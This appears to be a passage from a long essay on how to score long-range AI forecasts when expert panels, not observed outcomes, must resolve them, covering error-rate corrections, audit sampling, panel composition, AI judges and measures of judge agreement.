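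Corrected scores are meaningful only when averaged over many questions. A single one can be impossible to interpret by itself, such as a score of −0.125, which is better than perfect. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected score can be negative even when the original never is.

The correction also makes scores noisier. Liu and Chen show that the variance grows as s and f get closer together. For example, suppose two systems forecast events that all happened, and one always assigns 100% while the other always assigns 85%. With ground truth, one question is enough to show which is better. If the panel is wrong 10% of the time, it takes 100 questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error. At a 30% error rate, it takes about 930. When s equals f, the panel says yes equally often whether or not the event happened, so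 its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The organiser must also get the error rates right. Suppose they correct for errors of 10% in each direction, but the forecaster knows that the panel will wrongly say yes 20% of the time when the true answer is no. The forecaster's best report is then (0.361 − 0.1)/0.8 = 33%. This is only slightly closer to its belief of 23% than the 36% it would have reported without a correction.

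Scores for unlikely events are even more sensitive to errors in f, the assumed rate of mistaken yeses. If the organiser assumes 10% and the real rate is 5%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 3% chance gets the best expected score by reporting zero. Many of the most important questions about AI concern unlikely events, so the organiser needs a very good estimate of f for those questions.

### Finding the error rates

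An organiser can measure a panel's errors by including check questions whose answers are already known. For example, the organiser could ask the judges whether Americans used generative AI in more than 18% of work hours, give them everything except the published statistic, and compare their answer with that statistic. The organiser has to count the two kinds of error separately. If the correct answer to 100 of the check questions is yes and the panel answers no to 10 of them, the estimate of 1 − s is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Estimating f takes a similar number of questions whose correct answer is no.

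The judges mustn't know which questions are checks, or they may take more care over those. They also mustn't remember the answers, which is hard to ensure because experts have probably seen the published figures for their own field.

A bigger worry is that questions with ground truth are probably easier for a panel to judge. A panel that is wrong 5% of the time about work hours could be wrong 25% of the time about whether AI was essential to a proof. The best checks would resemble the questions that need a panel. For example, an organiser could ask the panel whether a team could have built a certain program with a certain budget, then pay engineers to try. Success would settle the question, but failure would leave some doubt. Few organisers could afford to do this a hundred times.

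An organiser can also estimate judges' error rates from how often they agree. Liu and Chen use three quantities: how often a randomly chosen judge says yes, how often two judges both say yes to the same question, and how often three do. Suppose these are 31%, 19.9% and 15.43%. If fewer than half of the true answers are yes, the only explanation that fits is that the true answer is yes for 30% of the questions, and each judge wrongly says no to 20% of those and wrongly says yes to 10% of the rest. The organiser has to know whether yes or no is the more common true answer, because a panel that was usually wrong could produce the same three percentages.

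The method needs no ground truth, but it requires the judges' mistakes to be independent. If most mathematicians are reluctant to credit AI, they will agree on wrong verdicts, and the calculation will treat their agreement as accuracy. The method also needs a lot of data. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), the estimates approach the true rates as the numbers of participants and events grow, and a panel of nine people judging thirty questions provides little data by that standard.

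The evidence that this works in practice comes from human judgments and forecasts. Liu and Chen tested their method on seven sets of judgments and on data from a forecasting competition. For the competition, scores computed without the true answers came close to the participants' real average Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that forecast whether research findings would replicate and used a version of the method for questions that nobody was going to resolve. In both cases the substitute for the true answers came from other participants rather than from experts who met after the event, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the method would work with a later panel.

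### When some questions are harder to judge

Natarajan and colleagues assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true answer. But panels will find some questions much harder than others, so an average error rate can be badly misleading.

Suppose the panel is always right on the clear-cut half of the questions and wrong on 20% of the difficult half. The organiser measures an average error rate of 10% and uses it to correct every score. Two systems forecast events that all happened. One assigns 100% to the clear-cut events and 50% to the difficult ones, and the other does the reverse. Against the true answers, both average 0.125. After the correction, the first averages 0.0625 and the second 0.1875. The second looks three times as bad because it was confident on the questions the panel sometimes gets wrong.

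The same thing happens if the panel's errors depend on the forecast. Suppose a system said 100% and the event didn't happen. If the panel errs 10% of the time, as assumed, the system's expected corrected score is 1, the correct value. But if the judges had been persuaded by reading the forecast, they might say yes 40% of the time. The expected score would then fall to 0.4 × (−0.125) + 0.6 × 1.125 = 0.625, so the system would gain from influencing the judges. An organiser who measured errors on check questions with no published forecast would not detect this.

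In theory, the correction can be extended to give every case its own error rates. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives this version, and the formula of Natarajan and colleagues is the special case in which the rates are the same for every case. But according to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), such corrections rely on knowing the rates for each case, and nobody will know how likely a panel was to misjudge one particular proof. A more realistic approach is to sort questions into a few groups, such as counterfactual questions and questions about present capabilities, and measure the errors in each. Each group then needs its own check questions. Ten groups with 200 checks each would need 2,000, probably more than the number of forecasts the panel was there to judge.

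### Scoring against a probability

The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen has proposed asking the panel for a probability instead of the yes or no assumed so far. After the event, well-calibrated experts would review what had been known beforehand and estimate the probability that a good forecaster should have given. If they settle on m, the score is (r − m)².

Take the 5% chance that forecasters gave in the summer of 2026 to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If the Riemann proof counts, the ordinary Brier score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, which is terrible. But unlikely things sometimes happen, and one event can't show whether 5% was unreasonable. If experts concluded that the evidence available that summer justified 20%, the score would be (0.05 − 0.20)² = 0.02. (They would know about the proof by then, so hindsight might push their estimate up.)

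The proposal is most useful for rare events. Suppose one system assigns a 3% probability, and another 1%, to each of a series of events whose true probability is 3%. The 1% forecast gets the better score on the 97% of questions where the event doesn't happen. The 3% forecast scores better on average, but only by 0.0004, and it takes about 1,200 questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. If the forecasts are scored against experts' probability estimates instead, and those estimates are off by about two percentage points at random, 16 questions are enough.

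Forecasters would also have more reason to work on these questions if they were scored against the experts' estimate. If a developer pays for a hundred extra searches that improve a system's estimate from 1% to 3%, the change will usually worsen its score against the actual outcome, but it would immediately improve its score against the experts' estimate.

This depends on experts being able to tell 1% from 3%, which is hard to learn. Training on questions with answers in whole percentage points gives no practice at distinguishing 0.004% from 0.008%. Gooen answers that people can sometimes calculate small probabilities, as with a lottery, or build them up from the chances of several separate steps. Sceptics think very unlikely events mostly happen for reasons nobody had put in a model. Their argument seems stronger for AI forecasts, because we have no long record of similar events from which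 to calculate the separate chances.

A more serious objection is that a forecaster who knows more than the experts will score worse for it. Suppose a system has good grounds for 90% but expects the experts to say 50%. If they do, reporting 90% earns a squared-error penalty of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and reporting 50% earns 0. If real outcomes were used instead, the system would expect a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 90% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. The experts have hindsight, but they might still decide that the outcome was a fluke. With a strong machine forecaster, the method could end up measuring how well the forecaster imitates weaker judges.

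One remedy is to check the experts' probabilities against outcomes where outcomes exist, and compensate forecasters whom the experts wrongly marked down. Another is to show the experts the system's reasoning. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen argues that experts need only good calibration and about the same information as the forecasters had. Gooen's example is a trusted judge who will say, ten years from now, how much a policy added to a country's GDP.

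If 30% is a calibrated estimate given all the available information, further research might move a judge to 10% or to 50%, but the forecaster can't predict which. Its best report is still 30%, and the research only adds luck to its score. An organiser could therefore spend less on judging and more on forecasting, provided the forecasters' information was sound. If every system relied on the same misleading benchmark, judges who read nothing else would approve forecasts that a little independent research would have shown to be flawed. Judges who start from the forecasters' arguments are also likely to be influenced by them.

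### Judging a random sample

An expert panel doesn't have to judge every question a machine forecaster answers. The forecaster can answer 10,000 questions in a day, while a panel of busy experts might judge 100 in a year.

Suppose the organiser picks each forecast for judging with 1% probability and multiplies the score of every judged forecast by 100. On average, each forecast then adds its own score to the total, because the 1% chance and the factor of 100 cancel out. The expected total and the forecaster's best report are therefore the same as if the panel had judged everything. If the organiser knows the panel's error rates, they can use the corrected score instead of the ordinary one, and the average will still be right.

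The sample can favour important questions. The organiser might send the panel every forecast about a catastrophe, each with a weight of 1, and one in 200 of the others, each with a weight of 200. But the organiser can't pick out the forecasts that look most doubtful and treat them as typical. The organiser should also draw the sample after the forecasts are stored, so that nobody can put extra effort into the ones that will count.

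*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment of this kind. Forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth van Norstrand, would conclude about the accuracy of various historical claims. She then evaluated only a random sample of the claims. The organisers pointed out that they could make the chance of a claim being selected as low as they liked, so her time did not limit how many claims forecasters could consider.

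The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out a version for betting in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). The paper proposed markets in which people would bet on scientific controversies and judges would settle the bets, decades later if necessary. Because careful judging can cost more than the bets are worth, Hanson proposed an "audit lottery".

In his example, two people have staked $10 between them on whether it will rain. The judge charges $5, but the rules allow only 10% of the stakes, or $1, to be spent on judging. So the whole $10 is gambled at about a one-in-five chance of becoming $50. If the gamble succeeds, 10% of the stakes is enough to pay the judge, who decides who gets the rest. If it fails, the bets are worthless and nobody needs a judge. The bettors can expect about the same winnings as before, apart from the fee.

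Hanson thought the main limit was people's dislike of risk. Most would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 than a one-in-a-billion chance of $1 billion. A machine forecaster has no savings to lose, but anyone who relies on its score faces a similar problem, because a small sample gives a noisy result. If Brier scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 0.02, which is larger than the 0.017 gap between models and superforecasters. The panel would have to judge 400 questions to halve that error.

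Judges can work faster if they take related questions together, so *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, a more recent proposal by Hanson, recommends choosing whole groups of related items at random. But forecasts on related questions tend to be right or wrong together. An organiser could learn less about a system's general accuracy from fifty verdicts about AI and mathematics than from ten verdicts on unrelated subjects.

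Under the same proposal, future historians would evaluate about 1% of today's scholars, and the money to pay the historians would be invested until then. The stock market has returned an average of 7% a year after inflation since 1871, and at that rate $1 becomes $1 million in 204 years. Over the ten years of a typical long-range AI forecast, $1 becomes only about $2, so an organiser would have to set aside at least half of the judging budget at the start.

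Some of the sampled questions will turn out to be impossible to judge. *News Error Markets*, in which Hanson applies the audit lottery to claims in news stories, handles this with a cheap first round where the judges either set a date and a fee for a full evaluation or declare that they can't judge the claim. An AI panel could do the same, but the average score would then cover only the forecasts the panel could judge, and a system that gave its worst answers to the vaguest questions would look better than it was.

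Hanson also wanted the judges' verdicts to be checked. In the 1990 proposal, judges receive part of their fee as bets that a later, independent and possibly better-funded group would uphold their verdict. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, he suggests that historians rank randomly chosen scientific papers after 30 years, and that each historian face a substantial chance, perhaps one in three, of having other historians re-evaluate those rankings 30 years later.

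A second round of judging would also help to estimate the error rates of a panel on AI. If a larger panel with more time re-examined a random tenth of the verdicts, the organiser would learn how often it overturned a yes and how often it overturned a no. The larger panel can be wrong too, and it may share the first panel's prejudices, so these figures would probably understate the errors. But they would come from the questions the organiser wants to score, whereas check questions with known answers are likely to be easier.

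## Choosing the judges

An organiser who picks good judges has fewer errors to correct later. But for long-range forecasts, the organiser has to decide how to pick the judges years before they vote, because forecasters need to know whose verdict they are predicting.

Murphy and colleagues, for example, told forecasters who would vote on AI progress in 2030: LEAP's experts, of whom 40% are computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy specialists. If the panel no longer exists by then, or its make-up has changed significantly, the Forecasting Research Institute will recruit another with the same mix.

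### Who appoints them, and who accepts

The institute's staff choose the panel, mostly by published criteria. They looked for computer scientists who were among the most-cited AI researchers or had written top-rated conference papers, and for economists who were among the most cited on AI or belonged to a standing US panel of economic experts. Industry members had worked on leading models or at well-funded AI companies, and policy members came from institutions prominent in the debate about AI. Invited experts could recommend others, who had to meet one of the same criteria or have enough academic citations. Publishing the criteria makes it harder to fill a panel with friends or optimists, which matters most when the organiser also built the forecasting system.

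Most invited experts don't take part. The institute's expanded lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey. The share was 11% for policy and 3.5% for industry. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents.

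Murphy and colleagues reweighted the forecasts to match the invitees, and their main results barely changed. That is reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for recorded traits. If experts who find AI exciting are more likely to join, and nobody measured excitement, the 2030 vote will be biased towards "rapid" and reweighting won't reveal the bias.

### Which fields count

After three surveys, LEAP no longer had the mix that forecasters had been told about. Of its 339 experts, 76 were computer scientists (22%, about half the stated share), 68 were economists (20%, twice the stated share), 76 worked in industry (22%) and 119 in policy (35%). The institute didn't define a "significant" change, so forecasters can't tell whether a panel like this one will vote or the institute will recruit a new one with the original mix.

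The difference between the panel's stated and actual mix of experts could decide a close vote. Suppose that one day 70% of computer scientists, 20% of economists, 50% of industry members and 45% of policy specialists think AGI exists. With the same opinions in each group, a panel with the stated mix would say yes, with 53% in favour, but one with the actual mix would say no, with 47% in favour.

So far, LEAP's experts from different fields haven't disagreed nearly that much. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. Experts disagreed a lot, but mostly within their own field. The organiser therefore probably has more to gain from choosing individuals carefully than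 from adjusting the quotas. But industry members' votes could differ from other people's more than their forecasts did, because by 2030 they may have spent years using systems that nobody else has seen.

The quotas also leave out some kinds of expertise that the vote seems to require. In the rapid scenario, AI writes a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, makes an album as good as a Grammy winner and fixes the plumbing in an unfamiliar house. The quotas reserve no places for editors, musicians or plumbers. A policy analyst who relies on critics' reviews of an AI novel is leaving the judgment to the critics. An organiser could have a few specialists assess each capability and report their findings to the main panel before it votes.

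For narrower questions, the institute looks for specialists. It will consult outside experts if official figures disappear, and five mathematicians will judge a Millennium Prize solution. Their expertise qualifies the mathematicians to judge how original the AI's contribution was, but it also means that some may have spent years on the problem themselves. Those who have could be reluctant to agree that mathematicians would have failed without AI.

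### How many judges

The right number of judges depends on whether the organiser wants to find a correct answer or measure a profession's opinion.

Suppose a question has a correct answer and each judge finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94%, and a majority of nine 98%. Adding more judges after that helps little. If the judges are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the question is outside their field, adding more makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

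Judges' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If one misleading benchmark leads every judge to the wrong verdict on a tenth of the questions, a panel of any size can be right at most 90% of the time. Adding one judge who relies on different evidence would therefore help more than adding ten who read the same reports.

Measuring a profession's opinion requires a large panel. If 55% of the profession thinks AGI exists, a panel of nine drawn at random will have a majority for yes only 62% of the time, compared with about 97% for a panel of 339. A small panel could still be the better choice if its members have a month to examine the evidence and the large panel's members have only 44 minutes. That is the median time the survey software recorded for LEAP's experts on each survey.

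### May the forecasters judge?

LEAP's experts predict how the panel will vote on the 2030 question and then cast the votes themselves. The institute plans to reward accurate predictions with prizes, so a panelist could improve her score by voting for whatever she predicted.

A judge who had also made a forecast would gain almost nothing by voting to improve her own score in a large panel. One vote among 339 moves the result by 0.3 percentage points. If she had forecast that 23% would choose "rapid" and the figure would otherwise be 30%, voting against "rapid" would cut her squared error from 0.0049 to about 0.0045. The temptation is much greater in a panel of five that decides by majority. If she had given an event a 10% chance and the other four judges were evenly split, her vote would decide whether her Brier score was 0.81 or 0.01.

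Pride may bias the judges more than the prize does. Murphy and colleagues quote one expert who called the rapid scenario "unhinged". If that expert is still on the panel in 2030, the institute will ask them whether the scenario has come true, and people don't like admitting that they were wrong. Unlike the prize, this motive doesn't get weaker as the panel grows, because every member who has publicly doubted rapid progress has the same reason to keep doubting it.

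The institute has reasons to trust the group anyway. It recruits people with different perspectives so that individual quirks should cancel out. A stubborn member like Karger's Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens, does little harm among 338 others. Murphy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which pooled expert estimates proved accurate. But pooling doesn't remove a bias that most members share.

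The institute may use reciprocal scoring to reward honest votes, which pays panelists more for predicting their peers' answers. But all the panelists can look up the average forecast from 2025, and those who expect their colleagues to answer close to it may do the same.

Two changes would help with most of this. The organiser could score each panelist against everyone else's votes, so that her own vote can't directly raise her score. Or the organiser could randomly assign half the panel to forecast and half to vote when the question opens. That halves the number of forecasts and votes, but it also removes most of the influence of pride on the votes, since the voters have no predictions to defend.

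A machine forecaster has no vote, so it can't cheat in this way. But if the organiser wants to know whether the machine beat the experts, a separate panel seems essential. Suppose LEAP's experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say "rapid" and a machine predicted 50%. If those experts were also the panel, their votes would decide whether they or the machine had won.

### When members leave and fields change

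LEAP pays its experts $2,000 a year, and many still drop out. The number completing each survey fell by 23% from the first to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. If it kept falling by 4% a month, fewer than one in ten would remain after five years. Losses usually slow once the least interested people have left, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later. Even so, the institute may well need its fallback rule.

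The members who stay won't be typical. A researcher who joins a leading lab may have no time for surveys, or her employer may forbid them. The panel would then lose the people with the best view of what AI can do.

Replacing members by quota gets harder as careers and fields change. The institute classifies experts by their current job, so a computer scientist who moves from a university to an AI company becomes an industry member. If half the academics did this, the institute would have to find new computer scientists and drop some industry members to restore the original mix, even though no one's knowledge had changed. Over ten years, the categories may stop making sense. A panel chosen in 2015 to judge AI in 2025 might have had no experts on large language models, because no one specialized in them yet.

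An organiser could instead fix the method of selection, for example by promising to draw the judges from the people who wrote the most-cited AI papers of the five years before the vote. This keeps the panel competent, but forecasters have to guess who those people will be. A fixed mix is easier to predict but more likely to go out of date. It would probably do harm in a twenty-year forecast, though I would expect it to do little in a five-year one.

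The old and new panels should overlap. If both vote on the same questions for a year, the organiser can see how much of any later change in the verdicts came from the change of judges.

### One named judge

The alternative to all these rules is to name one person. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months on questions about catastrophes. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median probabilities:

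| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A single judge, such as Nick Bostrom, costs less than a panel and can't produce a split vote. Forecasters can also read Bostrom's books to learn what he means by AGI, but the books may not settle it, and he can change his mind. He was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 needs a rule for replacing him after his death.

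It is also hard to know what such a forecast implies about AI. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of AGI by 2070, this time with a written definition and no judge. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, despite the longer time frame. More people answered the later question, and they had no incentive for accuracy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the most likely explanation is that forecasters expected Bostrom to accept something less than a full substitute for human labour, so reading the 20.5% as the chance of a fully automated economy would be badly misleading.

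Four years later the institute asked about AGI again, and this time replaced Bostrom with a majority of LEAP panelists.

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* also relied on a single judge, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, but she judged within weeks. The forecasters were predicting her conclusions about historical claims, one of which was that Britain's laws before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. The organisers recruited one group of forecasters from people interested in forecasting and effective altruism and another from an online platform for paid crowdworkers.

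The first group's combined forecast did well, with an average score about equal to giving 70% to the correct answer of a yes-or-no question. The crowdworkers did about as badly as someone who gives 5% to an event that happens, and so did Van Nostrand when the organisers scored the guesses she had made before doing the research. A good judge may therefore be unable to predict her own decisions, even when other people can.

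The organisers also valued the forecasts by how much they reduced uncertainty on important questions. Money spent on the better group bought 72% as much value as the same money spent on Van Nostrand. Paying her to do more research would have been cheaper, although forecasters could cover far more claims than she had time for. The sample was small, and the forecasts had been poor in two earlier, smaller trials.

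None of this shows that Van Nostrand was right about the Industrial Revolution. The organisers chose her for her record of publicly checking the claims in books and papers, and they admitted that outsiders would find it hard to share their trust in her. One commenter pointed out that a forecaster who thinks the judge is biased gains nothing by telling her so and does better by predicting the bias. The organisers suggested asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction of hers, since someone who predicts her accurately but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. They also suggested using several judges and scoring them on how well they predict what they would say after more research.

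She had read some of the forecasters' comments before she decided, so the forecasts may also have influenced the verdicts they were scored against.

### Judges with a stake

Some of the people who know the most about AI also stand to gain or lose from the verdict. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. An employee with shares in one of these companies has reason to want a panel to announce that AGI has arrived. A policy researcher who has spent ten years warning about AGI might want the same verdict, even with no financial stake in it.

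A minority with a stake in the result can decide it. Suppose industry members make up 15% of a panel, and 80% of them say AGI exists, compared with 48% of the other members. The panel would then vote yes by 53% to 47%, but without the industry members it would vote no by 52% to 48%.

Excluding all company staff would be a mistake if they are the only people who have used the newest systems. LEAP lets experts skip questions on which they have inside information, which is sensible for forecasters but not for judges, who ought to know as much as possible. It might be better to let company staff give evidence but not vote. If they do vote, the organiser should publish the result with and without their votes.

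In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared it had built AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. A great deal of money depended on the verdict, because OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the claim. The two companies therefore had opposed interests, which aren't necessarily bad for a panel. In commercial arbitration, for example, each side often picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third.

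But a panel like this would be a poor source of verdicts for scoring forecasts, because it would meet only if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. If OpenAI built AGI but had a reason not to declare it, there would be no verdict, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted AGI would look wrong. If another company built AGI first, the panel would not rule on it.

Stakes are harder to control when the judges are anonymous. On the prediction market Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA settle disputed questions, and those who own more tokens get more votes. In 2025 they had to decide whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. He had appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. The token holders ruled that it wasn't one, and bettors who lost money were furious.

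Token holders may have bet on the question they are voting on, and they don't have to disclose it. Holders who vote with the minority lose some of their tokens, so they have an incentive to vote as they expect the largest holders to, regardless of what Zelensky was wearing. That question was easier to judge than a long-range AI forecast, since everyone could look at the photographs. A token-holder vote on whether AI progress had been "rapid" would have the same problems, and voters would have no similarly direct evidence to check.

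### What medicine has learned

Medical researchers have used panels in this way for decades. To measure how accurate a new diagnostic test is, they need the correct diagnosis for each patient, and for some conditions no existing test provides it. In those cases, they often ask a few doctors to review each patient's records, including what happened later, and decide who had the disease. They then treat the panel's diagnosis as correct when they calculate the new test's accuracy.

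In 2013, Bertens and colleagues reviewed published studies that compared diagnostic tests with the diagnoses of expert panels. Most panels were small, and they varied in which specialists they included and how they reached a decision. Many papers left out basic facts about the panel, which makes their results hard to interpret. If a test agreed with the panel in 90% of cases, for example, the reader needs to know whether three specialists diagnosed each patient separately or one senior doctor persuaded two juniors.

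Forecasting organisers could publish with every score who chose the judges and by what criteria, how many judges refused or dropped out, what evidence the judges saw, and how the organiser combined their answers. Most of this information is easy to record at the time but nearly impossible to reconstruct ten years later.

### AI systems as judges

An organiser might also use AI judges instead of people. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses language models alongside people to judge the written reasoning that LEAP's forecasters submit for prizes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them the following January.

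Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question separately. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. A human expert then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four mistakes in the agents' answers. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

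Two of the four mistakes were wrong answers. In the other two, the agents answered questions they should have cancelled because the required data didn't exist. On their own, the Gemini agents would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. This is worrying in a judge of long-range forecasts, because missing data will be common and the right answer will often be that nobody can tell.

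The questions were also about as easy to resolve as forecasting questions get. The agents had drafted 14,073, and other agents threw out any that seemed ambiguous or that an AI might struggle to resolve. About one in nine was left after duplicates were removed. All concerned events from the previous three months, which news sites had just covered. A careful person could look up the answers, which made it possible for Bosse and colleagues to measure the error rate.

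No comparable record shows whether AI was essential to a proof. An AI judge could write a persuasive opinion, but the organiser could check it only by asking a human panel, which is what they were trying to avoid. Several AI judges wouldn't necessarily be much better than one. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on about 100. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. An AI judge from the same company as the forecaster may also share its misconceptions about the world and so approve its errors.

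For now, AI systems look more useful as the panel's researchers than as its judges. Before a 2035 panel votes on whether progress was rapid, agents could collect benchmark results, product release dates and prices, with a source for each. A person could check a sample of these facts in a few hours, much as Bosse and colleagues' expert did. The agents would still influence the verdict through what they chose to include, so it would be wise to have systems from different companies prepare the evidence separately and to let the judges search for themselves.

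## When the judges disagree

Even a well-chosen panel will often split. Suppose in 2026 a machine forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI systems will be able to do the work of a junior lawyer by the end of 2035. When five judges meet in 2036, three vote yes and two vote no. How the organiser should turn those votes into a score depends on why the judges split.

### Three reasons for a split vote

Judges may disagree about the facts. For example, a judge who voted no may not have seen a trial in which an AI system drafted contracts as well as first-year lawyers. More evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, if it exists, but it won't help much with counterfactual questions, such as whether mathematicians would have found a proof without AI.

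Judges may also read the question differently. If one thinks a junior lawyer's work includes meeting clients and another is thinking only of paperwork, more trial results won't resolve their disagreement. Discussion can, because it exposes the difference and lets the organiser rule on what the question means. But that ruling comes ten years after the forecast, and if the organiser decides that meetings count when the forecaster's stored reasoning was only about paperwork, the forecast will be scored on a question the forecaster didn't answer.

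Judges may agree on the facts and on what the question means but have different standards. Suppose they all accept that the best system makes a serious mistake in one contract out of 200. One judge thinks that is good enough, and another thinks no firm would keep a lawyer who made serious mistakes that often. Evidence won't remove this disagreement, and discussion may only get one of them to give way. The organiser should have put an acceptable error rate in the question before anyone made a forecast.

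The wrong remedy can increase disagreement among judges. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked groups of people to rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. They separated items that individual raters were unsure about from items on which raters were sure but disagreed. Extra context reduced uncertainty about the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. Guidelines from group discussion reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments. But when the researchers added context to every item, disagreement rose by about 2% and 3.5%, respectively.

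Those tasks are much simpler than judging AI progress, but a forecasting panel could easily copy the first step by asking each judge how confident they are. If judges who disagree are unsure, they probably need more evidence, but if they are confident, the problem is more likely to be the question.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how far independent judges give the same verdict on the same item, beyond what chance would produce. A common measure for two judges is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two judges each answer the same 20 questions:

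| | Judge B says yes | Judge B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A says yes** | 8 | 4 |
| **Judge A says no** | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 14 questions, or 70%. But they would often agree even if they answered at random. Judge A says yes 60% of the time and Judge B 50%, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of questions and both say no on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

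κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4.

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of judges and allows for missing verdicts, so it is more practical when panel members skip questions. For this table, alpha is 0.41.

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as they will be if the questions are about unlikely events. Suppose both judges say no to 18 of 20 questions, and each says yes to a different one of the other two. They agree 90% of the time. But two judges who each said yes at random to 5% of questions would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes another case of high agreement with a negative kappa.

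Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement in such data and prefer a measure called AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that AC1 stays close to the raw agreement rate in these conditions. In the example, AC1 is 0.89. That figure is fair if the aim is to measure how often the judges give the same answer. But these two judges have never agreed on a yes, and yes verdicts affect the scores most. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 after a no and 0.90 after a yes. The organiser should therefore publish the four counts along with whichever statistic they choose.

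### Turning five votes into a score

Here are the scores for the question about junior lawyers under six rules, alongside those of a second forecaster who said 60%. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Outcome used in the score | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Discussion and a new vote, with one yes voter switching | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| A chair who sides with the no voters | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
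| Dawid and Skene's model | 22% yes | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Mean of the votes | 60% yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| Score against each vote, then average | Three yes, two no | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The 90% forecast wins under majority vote and loses under every other rule. An organiser who picks the rule after seeing the votes can therefore pick the winner, so they should set the rule when they store the forecast.

Medical expert panels often decide by discussion. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, found that the panel decided in a meeting in 51 of 81 studies, while 17 studies combined individual assessments. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed eleven patients who might have had a neurodegenerative disease. Average consensus rose from 52% before discussion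 to 94% afterwards, but the experts' average confidence, initially 85%, did not rise.

Discussion may not make verdicts more reliable. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* cites earlier studies in which two groups of reviewers discussed the same submission separately. Agreement rose within each group, but agreement between the groups didn't improve and often fell. The trial itself found no evidence that the person who opened the discussion had a disproportionate influence, which would have been one explanation. Discussion may also have only a modest effect on final decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10–13% of grant proposals across the funding line. An organiser can get the benefit of discussion and still see its effect by collecting a written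 vote from each judge first.

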